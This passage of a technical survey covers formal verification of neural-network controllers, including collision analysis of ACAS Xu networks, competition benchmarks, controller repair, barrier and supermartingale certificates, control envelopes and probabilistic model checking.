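A verifier can also begin with the unsafe states and compute which earlier states lead to them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example in which this works better than forward analysis. A robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single box that encloses both paths also encloses the obstacle, so the forward analysis fails. The backward analysis computes the states from which the policy would drive the robot into the obstacle. None of them is a starting state, which proves the robot safe.

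Working backward from a collision is difficult because many inputs to the network can produce the same action. The verifier has to find all the earlier states in which the policy would have chosen the action that leads to the collision.

### Collisions in the standard benchmark

The ACAS Xu networks had served for years as the standard test case for single-decision proofs. One of the original properties is that the network advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this property does not show that the turn comes early enough or that a later advisory won't undo it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft do not collide.

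Their assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the equipped aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 ft with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran made the backward search manageable by rounding the state before it reaches the network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The rounded system has a finite number of inputs, so a verifier can run a network of any size or architecture on each one. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and traced each piece backward one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory assumed for that step. If the trace reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each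 other, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the equipped aircraft was slow and began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, about 60,000 ft away, but this was too late. In another, it was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

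Many of the collisions involved a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the equipped aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe in this range. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and further refinement found a collision at 964.1 ft/s when the aircraft used the original networks.

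The proof for the higher speeds covers only a system that includes the rounding step, not the original networks, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so the analysis could miss a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

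Simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions, first in level flight and then with a changing difference in altitude. In level flight, the average batch contained 17.07 collisions, or one in about 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million, so most batches contained none. The equipped aircraft flew no faster than 343 ft/s in any of the collisions with changing altitude, so those 150 million simulations did not reveal the failure at 964.1 ft/s.

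These results concern an early prototype. Its developers fitted the networks to a table computed by *dynamic programming*, which works out the best action for every state of a known model. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so it is unclear how many collisions come from the fitting rather than the table.

Later work has focused on simplified open-source versions of the system. For the vertical version, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe without a time limit and listed the unsafe regions in others. They point out that closed-loop tools have difficulty covering every state from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision. Near the boundary of this set of states, even a small over-approximation crosses the boundary, so the tools must either leave out some safe states or accept some unsafe actions.

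Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead corrected the network's errors with a second, smaller table. They ran the network on every point of the original table's grid and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. The aircraft checks the small table first and uses the network only if that table has no entry. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and a network and its small table together take up almost 1,000 times less space than the full table for the horizontal system and more than 10 times less for the vertical one.

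On the grid, the pair always gives the same advisory as the original table. This guarantees nothing about states between the grid points, and if the original table allows a collision, so does the pair. A closed-loop proof is still necessary, but it can now start from a specification that the software is known to match.

### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for closed-loop proofs. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks. The systems had 2 to 12 state variables and time horizons of 0.4 to 40 seconds. No network had more than a thousand neurons, whereas tools that verify single decisions can handle some image classifiers with over a hundred million parameters.

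| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by two tools in 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by all four tools in 2–33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools in 33 s and 58 min |
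| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Not proved for the full starting box |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved by one tool for a smaller starting box |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA needed only half a minute for the 12-variable quadrotor, but the four-variable docking problem remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's nonlinear safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The controller seemed to behave well in simulation, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded only with the range of starting speeds halved in both directions.

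In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole over 500 decisions, each of which can add to the error. CORA proved safety for a starting box with 40% of the original width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume.

The cruise-control problem resembles the car example but is easier. The cars start 79 to 100 m apart, with the lead car about 2 m/s faster, and the lead car then slows down gently. A proof that the follower keeps its distance for five seconds from these starting conditions does not cover the short gaps and high closing speeds near the losing set.

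The way a controller is trained can make a large difference to how easily it can be proved safe. In the navigation task, both controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the robust controller safe in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. JuliaReach could prove only the robust one safe. A team that knows it will need a closed-loop proof should therefore consider training on sets of states from the start.

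The results also depend on how each tool models the controller's timing. Three tools modeled a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between, and proved that it brings a pendulum into its target range within half a second. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be correct because the two models describe different systems.

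Progress on these benchmarks was slow over the past year. Some proofs became faster (JuliaReach cut one from 40 minutes to 14), but essentially the same problems remain unsolved as in 2025.

### When the proof fails

Tighter bounds or more splitting is sometimes enough to complete a failed proof. If not, the developer can narrow the operating range, as Bak and Tran did with speed. This often takes the least work, but something must then keep the system within that range during operation. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one of the unproved states.

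Retraining is the obvious alternative when the range has to stay as it is. It changes weights that affect the policy everywhere, so it can cause new failures while removing old ones. Repeated rounds of retraining and verification are also not guaranteed to end.

A more limited change is to block the action that leads directly to the violation, but by then it is usually too late to prevent it. In the earlier example, the car braked fully at each of the last sixteen decisions before the crash, and no other action would have been better. It would have been safe only if it had braked instead of coasting at the third decision, when the gap was still 10.5 m.

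### Repairing the decision that caused the failure

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) automates the search for that earlier decision. Its procedure, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped *cells* and take the same action everywhere within a cell. This makes the forward analysis easier, because the verifier can look up the action for each cell instead of bounding a network's output. The controllers in the paper's experiments can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning and compile into a digital circuit.

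ReachECO first runs a forward analysis, splitting the boxes along the cell boundaries. At every step it checks that no state between two decisions is unsafe and that no box intersects the part of the losing set found so far, which may initially be just the unsafe states. When a box fails, ReachECO looks for another action that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three steps from the box before that, and so on.

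Each of these searches resembles a game against the environment. ReachECO must find an action that leaves a safe action available from every box that can follow, and so on for the required number of steps. If every available action from a box leads into the known losing set, ReachECO adds the box to that set so that later searches can stop when they reach it.

For the car that crashed, ReachECO would have to backtrack through sixteen braking decisions to the third coasting decision, then search for seventeen safe steps from there. With 11 levels of braking and acceleration to choose from at each step, there would be 11¹⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, possible sequences. If ReachECO were given the losing set from the start, it would detect the mistake as soon as the car coasted into that set, and would only have to search one step ahead.

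Fixing different failures may require different actions in the same cell, but the controller can take only one. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe continuations it finds and passes them to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every requirement while staying close to the original controller. If no such choice exists, ReachECO goes back further. After a repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the first step that the change could affect, since the new action may lead to unchecked states.

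The final repair is a small additional circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there. The output is unchanged everywhere else.

Kresse and colleagues prove that, if the model of the dynamics is correct, any controller ReachECO reports as safe is safe for the stated horizon. They also prove that ReachECO always ends, returning either a repaired controller or "unknown". If it tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever one exists that the over-approximated model can confirm. A safe controller may therefore exist even when the answer is "unknown".

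#### Results on three tasks

In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 random test runs without a violation, but the forward analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and seven of its searches had to extend three steps ahead. The test runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. The controller may have had a rare fault in those cells, which 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out, or the over-approximation may have produced a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues did not establish which was the case, but the repair was small enough that a developer could accept it either way.

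The cruise-control task uses the same two-car model as the running example. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers and started them from about 96% of the states outside the losing set, up to a maximum gap. ReachECO repaired all five. The reachable set stopped growing in each case, so these results hold for unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because collisions had been cutting episodes short.

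The time needed depended strongly on what ReachECO knew about the losing set. For gaps of up to 30 m, the averages were:

| Information and available actions | Verification and repair time |
|---|---|
| Collisions only, 11 actions | 163 s |
| Losing states learned during the search, 11 actions | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed in advance, 11 actions | 11 s |
| Losing states learned during the search, full braking only | 5 s |
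| Exact losing set, 11 actions | 3 s |

For gaps of up to 100 m, the search with 11 actions was infeasible without the exact losing set because it had to look more than ten steps ahead. ReachECO still finished in 19 seconds when full braking was the only alternative, and it changed about 13% of the controller's behaviour. With the exact losing set, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8%.

Retraining compared poorly. One method retrained the same type of controller on the faulty regions and verified it again until it passed. This took only 25 seconds, but it changed about 97% of the controller's behaviour and required the exact losing set. Another method was given only the states that count as collisions and trained for 200,000 more steps. Even in testing, all of its controllers had violations.

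The third task is the spacecraft docking problem that the competition tools could not solve. ReachECO produced verified controllers for three training runs, starting from a larger set of states, and followed them for more than 850 steps until they docked. Each took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One controller needed no changes, and the one with the most violations needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These were new, cell-based controllers, so the competition's network remains unverified. The result is still encouraging for developers who are free to choose the type of controller.

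That choice is also the main restriction. ReachECO cannot repair an ordinary, already trained neural network unless the user replaces it with a controller that is constant within each cell. The three tasks have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge. A policy that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs, far too many to divide into cells this way.

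ReachECO also needs equations for the dynamics and a sound way to bound them, which Kresse and colleagues worked out separately for each task. If the equations give the car stronger brakes than it has, the repaired controller can still brake too late.

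## Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof that a car keeps its distance for five seconds does not cover what happens afterward, and a car journey has no fixed length. Extending the proof to a longer period rarely helps, because the boxes computed to contain the car's possible states grow until they include collisions that cannot happen. Proofs for unlimited time use induction instead. They show that the system starts in a safe set of states and that each decision made inside the set leads to another state inside it.

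Such a set is an *invariant*, meaning the closed loop never leaves the set after entering it. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever, and the prover only has to check one decision at a time.

Forward analysis sometimes produces an invariant as a by-product. If everything reachable at the next step already lies inside the boxes computed so far, the reachable set has stopped growing. This is why ReachECO's cruise-control results hold for unlimited time. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) verifies policies for cruise control, a bouncing ball and a balancing pole in the same way. Often the boxes never stop growing, and someone has to propose an invariant instead.

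For the car, a good proposal is the set of all states outside the losing set. The *margin* is p − v²/(2B), the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At a gap of 12.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the margin is 2.5 m. Full braking does not change the margin, since the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. Any gentler action reduces it. A policy that never lets the margin reach zero therefore never hits the car ahead.

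### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A *certificate* is a function or formula whose checked conditions prove a property of the closed loop for unlimited time. A *barrier certificate* proves safety. In discrete time, with s′ as the state that follows s under the policy, it is a function h with these properties:

- h(s) < 0 for every starting state s.
- h(s) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state s.
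- If h(s) < 0, then h(s′) < 0.

The states with h(s) < 0 then form an invariant that excludes every unsafe state. For the car, h can be the margin with its sign reversed. Many methods replace the last condition with the stricter h(s′) ≤ h(s), which is simpler to check but rules out some valid certificates.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system reaches a target. One version requires V to be positive outside the target and to fall by at least a fixed amount ε with every decision there. Since V cannot fall below zero, the system arrives within V(s₀)/ε decisions from its starting state s₀. The classical version, for a target that is a single point, requires only that V is zero at the target and is positive and falling everywhere else. If V and the closed loop are continuous and the state stays in a closed, bounded region, this proves that the state converges to the target.

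Proving that a controller reaches its target does not prove that it avoids a collision on the way. Suppose the car always brakes at 1 m/s² and the target is a closing speed of zero. The closing speed can serve as V because it falls by 0.1 m/s with every decision. From 10 m/s it reaches zero after 100 decisions. But if the gap starts at 12.5 m, the cars collide after 1.3 seconds at a closing speed of 8.7 m/s. The Lyapunov proof is still valid for the equations of motion because they allow the gap to become negative.

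A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety if one of its level sets separates the starting states from the unsafe states. V never rises, so a system that starts with V ≤ 10 stays in the set where V ≤ 10. In this example, that set contains every closing speed up to 10 m/s at every gap, including zero, so it cannot serve as a barrier.

### Proposing a certificate and searching for violations

When nobody can write a certificate by hand, a neural network can learn one. Training penalizes the network wherever a sampled state violates one of the conditions. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), a paper on barrier functions for control, points out that this training alone does not make the learned function a certificate, because the conditions must hold at all states, not only the sampled ones.

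A verifier can close this gap by searching the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and proposes a new function. This repeats until the verifier finds no violation.

In the car example, assume that the policy always brakes fully and that the closing speed is at most 10 m/s. Suppose the learner first proposes the set of states in which the gap in metres is greater than the closing speed in metres per second (p > v). The verifier finds a violation at a gap of 10.1 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 9.125 m and the closing speed is 9.5 m/s, so the car has left the set. The car is still safe because it is outside the losing set. Every state in the proposed set is also safe, but the induction does not apply because the car can leave the set.

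The learner next proposes the set where p > 0 and p > 2v. At speeds of up to 10 m/s, full braking reduces 2v by 10 m every second, and the gap shrinks by at most 10 m every second. The car therefore stays in the set, and the verifier accepts it. The certificate is valid but excludes many safe states, because at 10 m/s it requires a gap of more than 20 m, twice what the car needs.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes work by Mandal and colleagues that runs this loop with neural certificates. The loop strengthens the assurance but takes extra computation, and it becomes difficult as the certificate, the policy or the number of state variables grows. It is also not generally guaranteed to end.

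Checking a neural certificate is usually harder than checking a single decision, because the verifier has to bound the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate together to compare h(s) with h(s′). For a Lyapunov function with a single target point, the decrease also shrinks toward zero near the target, so even a small bounding error there can prevent a proof.

Recent methods address this problem with tighter bounds and more parallel computing. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the second and third derivatives of the learned function and runs branch-and-bound on graphics processors. This made verification substantially faster than earlier approaches, and the method worked in simulations of six systems. The computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which compares a new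 Lyapunov verifier with α,β-CROWN, reports that one part of a problem was still unsettled after branch-and-bound had explored 136 million nodes.

For barrier certificates that are ReLU networks, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds if and only if the certificate is valid, so its algorithm can both prove and refute certificates. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods in this area assume full knowledge of the system, and many rely on solvers whose running time grows exponentially with network depth.

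### A rule for each decision

The car's margin already serves as a certificate, so there is no need to learn one. The remaining step is to work out which actions keep the margin positive.

Suppose the policy chooses a closing acceleration a, negative for braking, and holds it for a control period of T seconds. The gap shrinks by vT + aT²/2, and the closing speed becomes v + aT. To be outside the losing set at the end of the period, the car needs a remaining gap of more than (v + aT)²/(2B). The action is therefore safe if

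p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

The right-hand side is largest for the strongest acceleration the car can produce, A. If the inequality holds with a = A, the policy may do anything for the next period. For v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the three terms are 1 m, 0.01 m and 10.404 m, so the gap must exceed 11.4 m. Gentler actions need less:

| Action for the next 0.1 s | The gap at 10 m/s must exceed |
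|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11.41 m |
| Coast | 11.00 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 10.59 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 10.20 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10.00 m |

Subtracting v²/(2B) from the right-hand side gives the margin that an action uses up, (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2). This is 1.41 m for full acceleration, 1 m for coasting and zero for full braking. The rule therefore allows full braking in every state with a positive margin, so a policy that follows the rule always has a safe action and its margin never reaches zero.

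The formula compares gaps only at the end of the period. If the cars are still approaching each other then, the gap is smallest at the end, so this comparison is enough. If braking at a rate b brings the closing speed to zero partway through the period, the gap is smallest at that moment, so the full rule also requires p > v²/(2b).

The car that coasted three times before crashing broke the rule at its third decision. The gap was then 10.5 m, and coasting requires 11 m, so checking that decision alone is enough to find the fault.

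The control period has a large effect on the gap the car needs to accelerate safely. If the policy decided only twice a second, that gap would have to be more than 17.35 m at 10 m/s.

### Proving that a network follows the rule

Such a set of rules is a *control envelope*. It lists the actions that are safe in each state and lets the controller choose among them. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, transfers an envelope's safety proof to a neural network.

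The first step is to prove the envelope safe in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. The car's program is a loop. In each pass, the controller picks any action the envelope allows, and the cars then move according to their equations for at most T seconds. A person supplies the invariant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that it holds at the start, implies p > 0 and still holds after every pass. The number of passes is arbitrary, so the proof covers a trip of any length. It also covers irregular timing, as long as consecutive decisions are never more than T seconds apart.

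The tool ModelPlex, which can also generate runtime monitors, then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the allowed actions. For the car, this formula is essentially the inequality above, and full braking is always allowed.

The last step checks only the network. A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's output violates the formula. If there is none, the envelope allows every action the network takes, and Teuber and colleagues prove that the closed loop with the network is then safe for unlimited time. The verifier checks a single-decision property, so it does not have to follow the cars through time.

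The query is still difficult for ordinary tools because the formula contains squares and products such as v² and av, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore bound each curved constraint with straight lines, divide the input space into non-overlapping pieces, and send each piece to an ordinary verifier. A counterexample may be spurious because the straight-line bounds are approximate. But a ReLU network is linear in some region around each counterexample, so an exact solver can test the original formula there without encoding the whole network. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The car problem needed only 20 queries. For one of the aircraft problems, the method reduced up to 39 trillion logical combinations to about 19,000 queries.

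#### Cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues tested four closed-loop tools on the larger car-following network, using only 0.009% of the state space. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the other three proved nothing. Their own tool took 124 seconds to verify the retrained network for unlimited time over almost the whole range. The comparison favours their tool, because it started from a known invariant and the others had only the equations. However, six general-purpose solvers given the same formula and network as their tool also failed, three of them after 12 hours.

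The aircraft study used vertical collision avoidance networks, one for each previous advisory and each with 270 ReLUs, and an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe. With the other aircraft in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe. The other six networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one unsafe encounter, the network advised a climb and then reversed to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two safety proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a less thorough search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was not in level flight.

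In the last study, a network steered an airship through changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier found it unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

#### A highway with an unpredictable car ahead

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) removed the assumption that the lead car keeps a constant speed. In its model, the lead car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits, and the follower's reaction time and braking power may also vary. The envelope's allowance for the distance lost before the next decision is again (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2), but v is now the follower's own speed instead of the closing speed.

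They trained a network in a standard highway simulator and checked it against the envelope. The verifier returned 14,917 regions with unsafe actions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes with normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all 538. The remaining regions may still be unsafe, because the envelope has to allow for everything the front car might do, and a simulation shows only one possibility.

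The front cars in training had rarely braked hard, so Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops. The new network completed 1,000 test runs from randomly chosen starting states behind a hard-braking car without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a hard-braking front car.

| Network | Result | Verification time |
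|---|---|---|
| Car following, retrained | Proved except at gaps under 8 cm | 124 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | Proved for level intruders | 21 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | Proved for level intruders | 17 min |
| Aircraft, six other networks | 5,259–49,428 unsafe regions each | 3.7–5.5 h each |
| Highway car, first network | 14,917 unsafe regions | 3.6 h |
| Highway car, second network | 11,059 unsafe regions | 1.9 h |

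Most of the long run times come from listing every unsafe region. Finding the first counterexample for an aircraft network took 2 to 83 minutes.

All these proofs assume that the network's arithmetic is exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the approach to the rounding errors of real computers. It models the system as a game in which the controller must keep the system safe while an opponent slightly disturbs the controller's sensing, computation and actions. A controller that wins this game is safe despite any rounding errors within the assumed limits.

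### Random dynamics and probability bounds

An envelope has to hold even in the worst case. When disturbances are random and the worst case is very unlikely, a bound on the probability of failure can be more useful.

A *supermartingale certificate* provides such a bound. It is a function W that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most W(s₀), the value of W in the starting state. If the probability were higher, the unsafe outcomes alone would bring the average of W above W(s₀), which is impossible because the average never rises.

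Suppose the car ahead drives unevenly, so that each second the gap either grows by 1 m, with probability 0.6, or shrinks by 1 m, with probability 0.4. Let W = (2/3)ᵖ, where p is the gap in metres. W is 1 at a gap of zero and 0.0173 at 10 m. One second after a gap of 10 m, W is either 0.0116 or 0.0260, and its expected value is still 0.0173. The probability that the cars ever collide from a gap of 10 m is therefore at most 1.7%, however long the drive lasts. From 20 m it is at most 0.03%.

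*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends this idea to more complex requirements, including those expressible in temporal logic. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a differently scaled version, in which the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states. The system then reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, or 99.9% for β = 1,000. The paper's training method enforces the conditions over the whole state space instead of checking them afterwards. It outperformed the earlier method it was compared with, but it works only for systems with up to five dimensions.

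### Using the value function as a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already learn a *value function* V, which gives the expected return from each state under the current policy. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that V can serve as a certificate if the reward is chosen correctly.

In the simplest case, the policy receives a reward of 1 for each step in a target set and 0 elsewhere. With discount factor γ, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, where V is the policy's expected return from the current state. As the system approaches the target, future rewards are discounted over fewer steps, so on average V rises and W falls. A more general reward covers every requirement that linear temporal logic can express. These certificates show that a policy meets its requirement with probability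 1, but unlike the certificate in the car example, they do not bound smaller probabilities.

The theorem requires an invariant that contains the starting states and that the policy never leaves. From every state in the invariant, the policy must reach the target with probability 1, and the expected time to reach it must stay below a single bound that holds for all of these states. These assumptions come close to the property that the user wants to prove. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable certificate exists when the policy is good enough, and where to look for one, but it does not turn a trained value function into a proof.

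Before a learned value function counts as a proof, a verifier must check the certificate's conditions on the function itself, at every state of the invariant. Small errors can make this check fail. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity starts at 100 and halves at every step, with random noise of up to 0.1, until it settles between −1 and 1 after seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the exact value at the start is about 93, and it rises by 1% per step. If a network's estimate were slightly more than half a percent too high at one state and as much too low at the next, the value would appear to fall, and the function would not pass. A policy can perform well with much larger errors, as long as the estimates still rank its actions correctly.

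Abate and colleagues tested the theorem on a slippery maze of 20 × 20 cells, in which a move goes sideways a third of the time. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that satisfies it with one that does not. The certificate was valid for only the eight policies that satisfy their requirements, in agreement with PRISM, an established tool for verifying finite random systems. But they computed the values exactly by solving linear equations and found the invariants by exploring every reachable state. They leave continuous systems and neural value functions to future work.

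### Finding the invariant and trusting the model

Marzari and colleagues object that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The verifier no longer has to track the system's behavior over time, but someone must find an invariant and write down the dynamics.

Finding the invariant can be the hardest part of the work, but some well-studied problems already have safe envelopes, such as the one by Jeannin and colleagues for aircraft. The proof of an envelope remains valid when the network changes. *CESAR* (2023) automatically derives the conditions under which each action is safe. For example, if a train must stop before the end of the track, braking is always safe and accelerating is safe only while enough track remains. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to plan a safe strategy and list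 the assumptions behind it, then translates the plan into formal constraints. A bad guess at an invariant wastes time, but it cannot lead to a false proof as long as a sound prover checks it. Someone must still confirm that the listed assumptions hold in practice.

The objection is stronger for the dynamics, because a prover cannot detect that its equations are wrong. For a follower at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, correct proofs give different minimum gaps depending on what they assume about the lead car. If the lead car keeps its speed, a gap of 11.4 m is enough for any action by the follower. If the lead car may brake at 5 m/s² and the follower can do the same, the follower needs 90 m to stop and the lead car only 40 m. The envelope that Prebet and colleagues derived also allows for one more decision at full acceleration, so it requires a gap of more than 54.2 m.

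The policy's actions can also differ from those in the model. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator's default "brake" action only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responds by accelerating to 15 m/s. They had to train a new network with direct control of the brakes before their proof could apply. Even then, some simulated cars crashed while braking fully from states proved safe. These crashes were artifacts of the simulator, which calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

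Probability bounds for unlimited time can be especially sensitive to the model. In the example with the uneven driver, the certificate bounds the collision risk at 1.7% from a gap of 10 m. If the gap grows with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, the true risk is 13%. If growing and shrinking are equally likely, the cars are certain to collide eventually. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of a probabilistic guarantee can be saved when the dynamics change after certification, for example because of a water spill, but saving any of it requires knowing that the dynamics have changed.

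Even with a perfect model of the cars, this proof method cannot cover a policy network that takes camera images as input. The envelope is a formula about gaps and speeds, and the network in the proof receives these numbers as inputs. To verify an image-based network, the verifier would need a formula describing which images can occur at a gap of 10.5 m, and nobody has one.

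## Bounding the probability of failure where no proof is available

Sometimes nobody can complete a proof, because the policy reads camera images, the dynamics exist only as a simulator, or the over-approximation is too loose. An engineer may still be able to show that failure is rare. Papers use the phrase "formally verified" for claims of very different strength, so it helps to keep three of them apart:

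- A proof for all cases states that the car never collides, whatever the disturbances do within their assumed limits.
- A computed probability states, for example, that the car collides in 0.008% of approaches. It is exact if the probabilities in the model are right.
- A confidence bound states, for example, that with 95% confidence the car collides in at most 0.3% of approaches. It comes from test runs, and bad luck can make it wrong even when every assumption holds.

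### Computing a probability within a model

Suppose the car's policy always commands full braking, but each command has an independent 1% chance of failing, in which case the car coasts for a tenth of a second. The car starts with a gap of 12.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, so its margin is 2.5 m. A successful command lowers the closing speed by 0.5 m/s and leaves the margin unchanged. A failed command reduces the margin by 1 m at 10 m/s and by 0.5 m at 5 m/s.

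The closing speed can take 20 positive values and the margin 50, which leaves at most 1,000 states to consider before the car either stops closing in or enters the losing set. With their transition probabilities, these states form a *Markov chain*, which is a Markov decision process with no choice of action left. A collision requires at least three ignored commands, and solving one linear equation per state gives its probability as 0.0077% per approach, or about one in 13,000.

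*Probabilistic model checking* automates this calculation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies it to trained policies that choose actions at random. The program starts at the initial state, queries the network for its action probabilities, and adds to its model every state that a possible action can lead to. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It then multiplies the policy's probabilities by the environment's. If the policy chooses "up" 30% of the time and "up" leads to cell B 20% of the time, this route to B has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The model checker Storm then computes the probability in question. The network can be any size because the program only queries it.

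| Task | Question | Most likely action only | Actual policy | States | Time for actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Does it cross the road? | 70% | 70% | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber | Does it ever collide? | 0% | 100% | 40,960 | 22 min |
| Avoidance | Does it collide within 100 steps? | 84% | 84% | 15,625 | 22 min |

An earlier shortcut considered only the policy's most likely action in each state. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, it gave a collision probability of zero, although the actual policy is certain to collide. This probability covers unlimited time, so presumably even a rare bad action happens eventually.

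The number of states is the main limit. In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid, which gives 25³ = 15,625 ways to place the three objects. A 10 × 10 grid would allow a million placements, and a fourth object would raise that to 100 million. Continuous quantities must first be rounded, and the computed probability then describes the rounded system. For the car, gaps of up to 100 m in steps of 0.1 m and closing speeds of up to 30 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s make 300,000 states. A second car with its own gap and speed brings the total to 90 billion. The policy also has to act on the current state alone.

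Later applications have therefore kept to problems that are already finite. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a sepsis treatment policy in a model that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy reached the highest survival probability possible in that model. However, it relied mainly on the doses already given instead of the patient's changing condition, an approach that might not work for other patients. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to maintaining a network of bridges.

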